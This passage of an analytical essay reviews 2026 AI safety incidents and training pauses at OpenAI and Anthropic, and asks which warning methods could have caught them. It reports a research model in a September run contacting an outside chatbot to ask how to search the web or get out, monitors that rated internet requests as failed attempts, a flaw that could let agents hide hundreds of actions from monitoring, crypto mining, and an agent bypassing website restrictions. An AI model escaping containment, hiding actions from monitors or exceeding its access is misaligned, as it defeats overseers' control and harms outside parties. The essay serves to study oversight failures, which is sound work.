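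Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14 revealed more ordinary failures. For eleven months, the company had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings in the report, though neither went above "low". It said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for them.

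Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises a separate lapse, in which Anthropic mistakenly let training act on the model's chain of thought. Redwood Research considers this especially serious because such training can distort the measurements developers plan to use to decide when to pause. A mistake in one run can therefore weaken the evidence used to review the next run.

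On the day it published the Risk Report, Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. It argued that these safeguards prevented the misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts this position with OpenAI's announcement four days later that it had paused some model work.

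The argument depends on the safeguards working as described, but according to the same document, one of them had failed for eleven months. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed its own pause of several weeks. If that pause began soon after the July incidents, some training was probably on hold when the company said a pause was unnecessary. Anthropic could reply that it meant only a general halt was unnecessary, and that it had stopped just its riskiest work. That would put its position quite close to OpenAI's, since OpenAI also continued smaller-scale training.

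### The September run and the second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a training environment was trying to identify the author of a blog post. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of the run's safety case, which rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

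The first assumption was false. The model reached an outside chatbot and sent it clues about the author, along with questions about how to search the web or find another way out. The replies were mostly useless, and the model told its user that it could not identify the author.

The second assumption was partly right. Monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, inside OpenAI's 30-minute target, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But when OpenAI searched its logs, it found other internet requests that the monitors had rated as less serious than they were. The monitors had sometimes classified a request as a failed attempt to reach the internet because it returned nothing useful.

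The largest failure came after the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. That was probably about two hours longer than OpenAI's August procedure allowed. The safety case therefore needed a third assumption, that OpenAI could stop the run promptly once it detected a problem. If the full document contained that assumption, a drill before the run might have shown it was wrong.

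OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the model's reward signal had correctly penalised this behaviour. Instead, it would start a new run with further alignment improvements, losing at least some of the computation it had used. Kahn concludes that the security improvements OpenAI had announced in August were insufficient.

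During the pause, OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines and had teams of AI agents attack its own training environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its environments and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Reviewers could not have found these flaws by only reading a plan, which is good evidence for attacking the training environment before a risky run starts.

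OpenAI itself decided when the evidence was good enough to restart training. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks developers can solve containment failures as they would other engineering problems, though he wants them to spend far more on verification and welcomes outside auditors. Zinner asks whether outside auditors should see the evidence before a developer restarts training. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments only in mid-November, more than six weeks after training resumed.

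METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot earlier in the year. On 22 October, they reported several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. A reviewer who knew of these findings in September would have had good reason to doubt the safety case's second assumption.

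### A cancelled release and a delayed run

OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new model in late September, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), which compares press coverage of the decision, identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Researchers had raised the safety concerns that led to the decision. The decision kept the model from customers, but OpenAI had already trained it.

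Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is the only disclosed case in which a developer clearly held back a run before training and without an incident, although the company's experience over the summer may well have influenced the decision.

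### Which warnings could have come first

The table applies each source of warning to seven events. "Yes" means the warning would probably have led to a closer look beforehand, which might still have ended in approval.

| Event | Compute trigger | Capability forecast | Expert panel | Screening form | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | Unlikely: RL often adds little to total compute | No: test scores do not show where an agent will apply its skills | Unlikely: few people would have thought of it | Yes: an outside network was within reach if one barrier failed (question 5) | Firewall alerts |
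| New failures in OpenAI's long-running model | Unlikely: the trouble came from persistence on long tasks | Partly: trends in task length show when longer work becomes possible, but not how a model will behave | Possibly, with a question about persistence | Yes: the set-up was new (question 10) | Limited use by employees |
| Hugging Face incident | No: it was an evaluation, with no training | Partly: hacking skill was foreseeable, but not the target | Possibly, if panellists had seen the earlier signals | Yes: one barrier could fail, and monitoring was incomplete (questions 5 and 6) | OpenAI found the attack in progress |
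| Incidents in evaluations of Claude models | No: these were evaluations too | Partly, for the same reason | Unlikely for the partner's error; possible where AISI gave internet access | Yes: question 5 | A review of past runs, and AISI's report |
| Astra's Critical hacking ability | Possibly: a large planned run could get a review, but because of its size | Yes: OpenAI had treated a model as High in February, and Critical was the next level | Possibly, though forecasters in 2025 set hacking scores too low | Probably: question 8, if training was meant to improve hacking, or question 2 | Planned evaluations |
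| September run | Possibly, if OpenAI counted RL compute separately | No: the task was a search, and no threshold was involved | Possibly, with a separate estimate for each assumption | Yes, but the run already had a safety case | A monitoring alert during the breach |
| Gap in Anthropic's biology filters | No: this was a running service | No: the model's ability was not the problem | No: nobody would have asked | No: nobody was proposing an experiment | Anthropic noticed after eleven months |

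In four of the seven cases (ROME, Hugging Face, the Claude evaluations and the September run), the developer or evaluator learned of the problem only after a model had acted outside its limits. A compute trigger would not clearly have flagged any of the seven, and a forecast would clearly have flagged only Astra. The screening form does best because it includes questions about access and monitoring.

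However, this comparison unfairly favors the form, because its questions draw on incidents like these. The form would also flag many harmless runs. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, refers to 141,006 evaluation runs that the company had reviewed, or about 47,000 for each of the three incidents it reported. Nobody could review that many runs one by one. But many of them presumably shared a small number of test environments, so a single review of each environment could have covered thousands of runs.

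The form also relies on what the team knows. Question 2 is whether training will reward or penalise the written reasoning. A team at Anthropic that was about to do this by accident would have answered "no" in good faith, and only a check of the training code or the finished logs would have caught the mistake. The September run points to a similar limit, because one of the main assumptions in OpenAI's safety case was false.

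### What developers have not disclosed

Outsiders see only the events that developers, evaluators or victims disclose. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for reporting misalignment and published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. One of these agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September.

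Anthropic's disclosures have gaps too. Casar's office asked the company to confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. The August Risk Report contains a redacted incident. According to The Next Web, Claude read the redacted passage, judged it important and said that Anthropic could publish it in some form. The report moderately reassured Zvi because he had expected mistakes at least as bad, but he was assuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst ones.

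Most of the detailed evidence comes from these two companies, but this doesn't mean their competitors are safer. A developer that monitors less will find fewer incidents and so have fewer to disclose.

There is also no count of the runs that started without review and did no harm, so nobody can calculate how often screening fails or how many reviews would have been unnecessary. Successful reviews done before a run are almost as hard to detect. If a reviewer at Google persuaded a team to remove a network connection last spring, the company would have had no incident to report and no reason to announce the change. Public evidence therefore probably understates both how much internal review achieves and how many incidents occur.

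### Did the policies do the work?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least eight decisions to stop, hold or delay work. Incidents prompted four of them: OpenAI's halt in its research clusters, its two-week RL pause, its second pause in September, and Anthropic's pauses over the summer. A written threshold led to the slowdown on Astra, including the hold on the largest run. OpenAI withdrew the long-running model after employees noticed failures, and canceled a release because of researchers' concerns. Anthropic's management chose to delay pretraining.

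People who see this as a success can point to the work that developers delayed or abandoned. OpenAI abandoned the rest of one model's training, kept its largest run on hold and left significant Astra work waiting for new infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a good sign, because what matters is that developers take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

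In line with Toner's argument, OpenAI tied its August restart to new requirements instead of a date. But the September incident came 23 days later, so either the requirements were not strict enough or OpenAI had not fully met them. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after that incident. The pauses show that a developer will stop when it sees a serious problem, but not that it will wait long enough to be sure the problem is fixed.

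Critics can also point out that both companies changed their rules as their models approached the thresholds. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in the same month that it first thought a model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to models nearing OpenAI's thresholds. Critics can also cite the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team in August. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and in late September an employee with the title "RSI Preparedness Lead" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) was still speaking publicly about the second pause. Even if the team was not disbanded, reorganising the people who assess such risks during the first Critical case was poor timing.

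The change at OpenAI is not clearly a retreat, since the company also made monitoring compulsory. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a better example for the critics. It used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now applies only to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold, since the company says they may provide significant uplift to such people, but it says they do not meet the new one.

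Anthropic may have a good reason for the change, since "significantly help" is vague and a useful biology tool helps almost everyone to some extent. But a company that revises a threshold just as its models reach it should expect outsiders to doubt its reason. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, which might have settled that doubt, but as of August it had not asked for one.

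The evidence supports the critics' account of what started most of the stops, but it also supports the companies' claim that they were willing to stop. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expects future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. OpenAI's threshold for Astra worked because it described an ability that evaluators could test, and because the company acted while the result was still uncertain. No such rule required Anthropic to delay pretraining, so under more competitive pressure the same managers could decide differently without breaking their policy.
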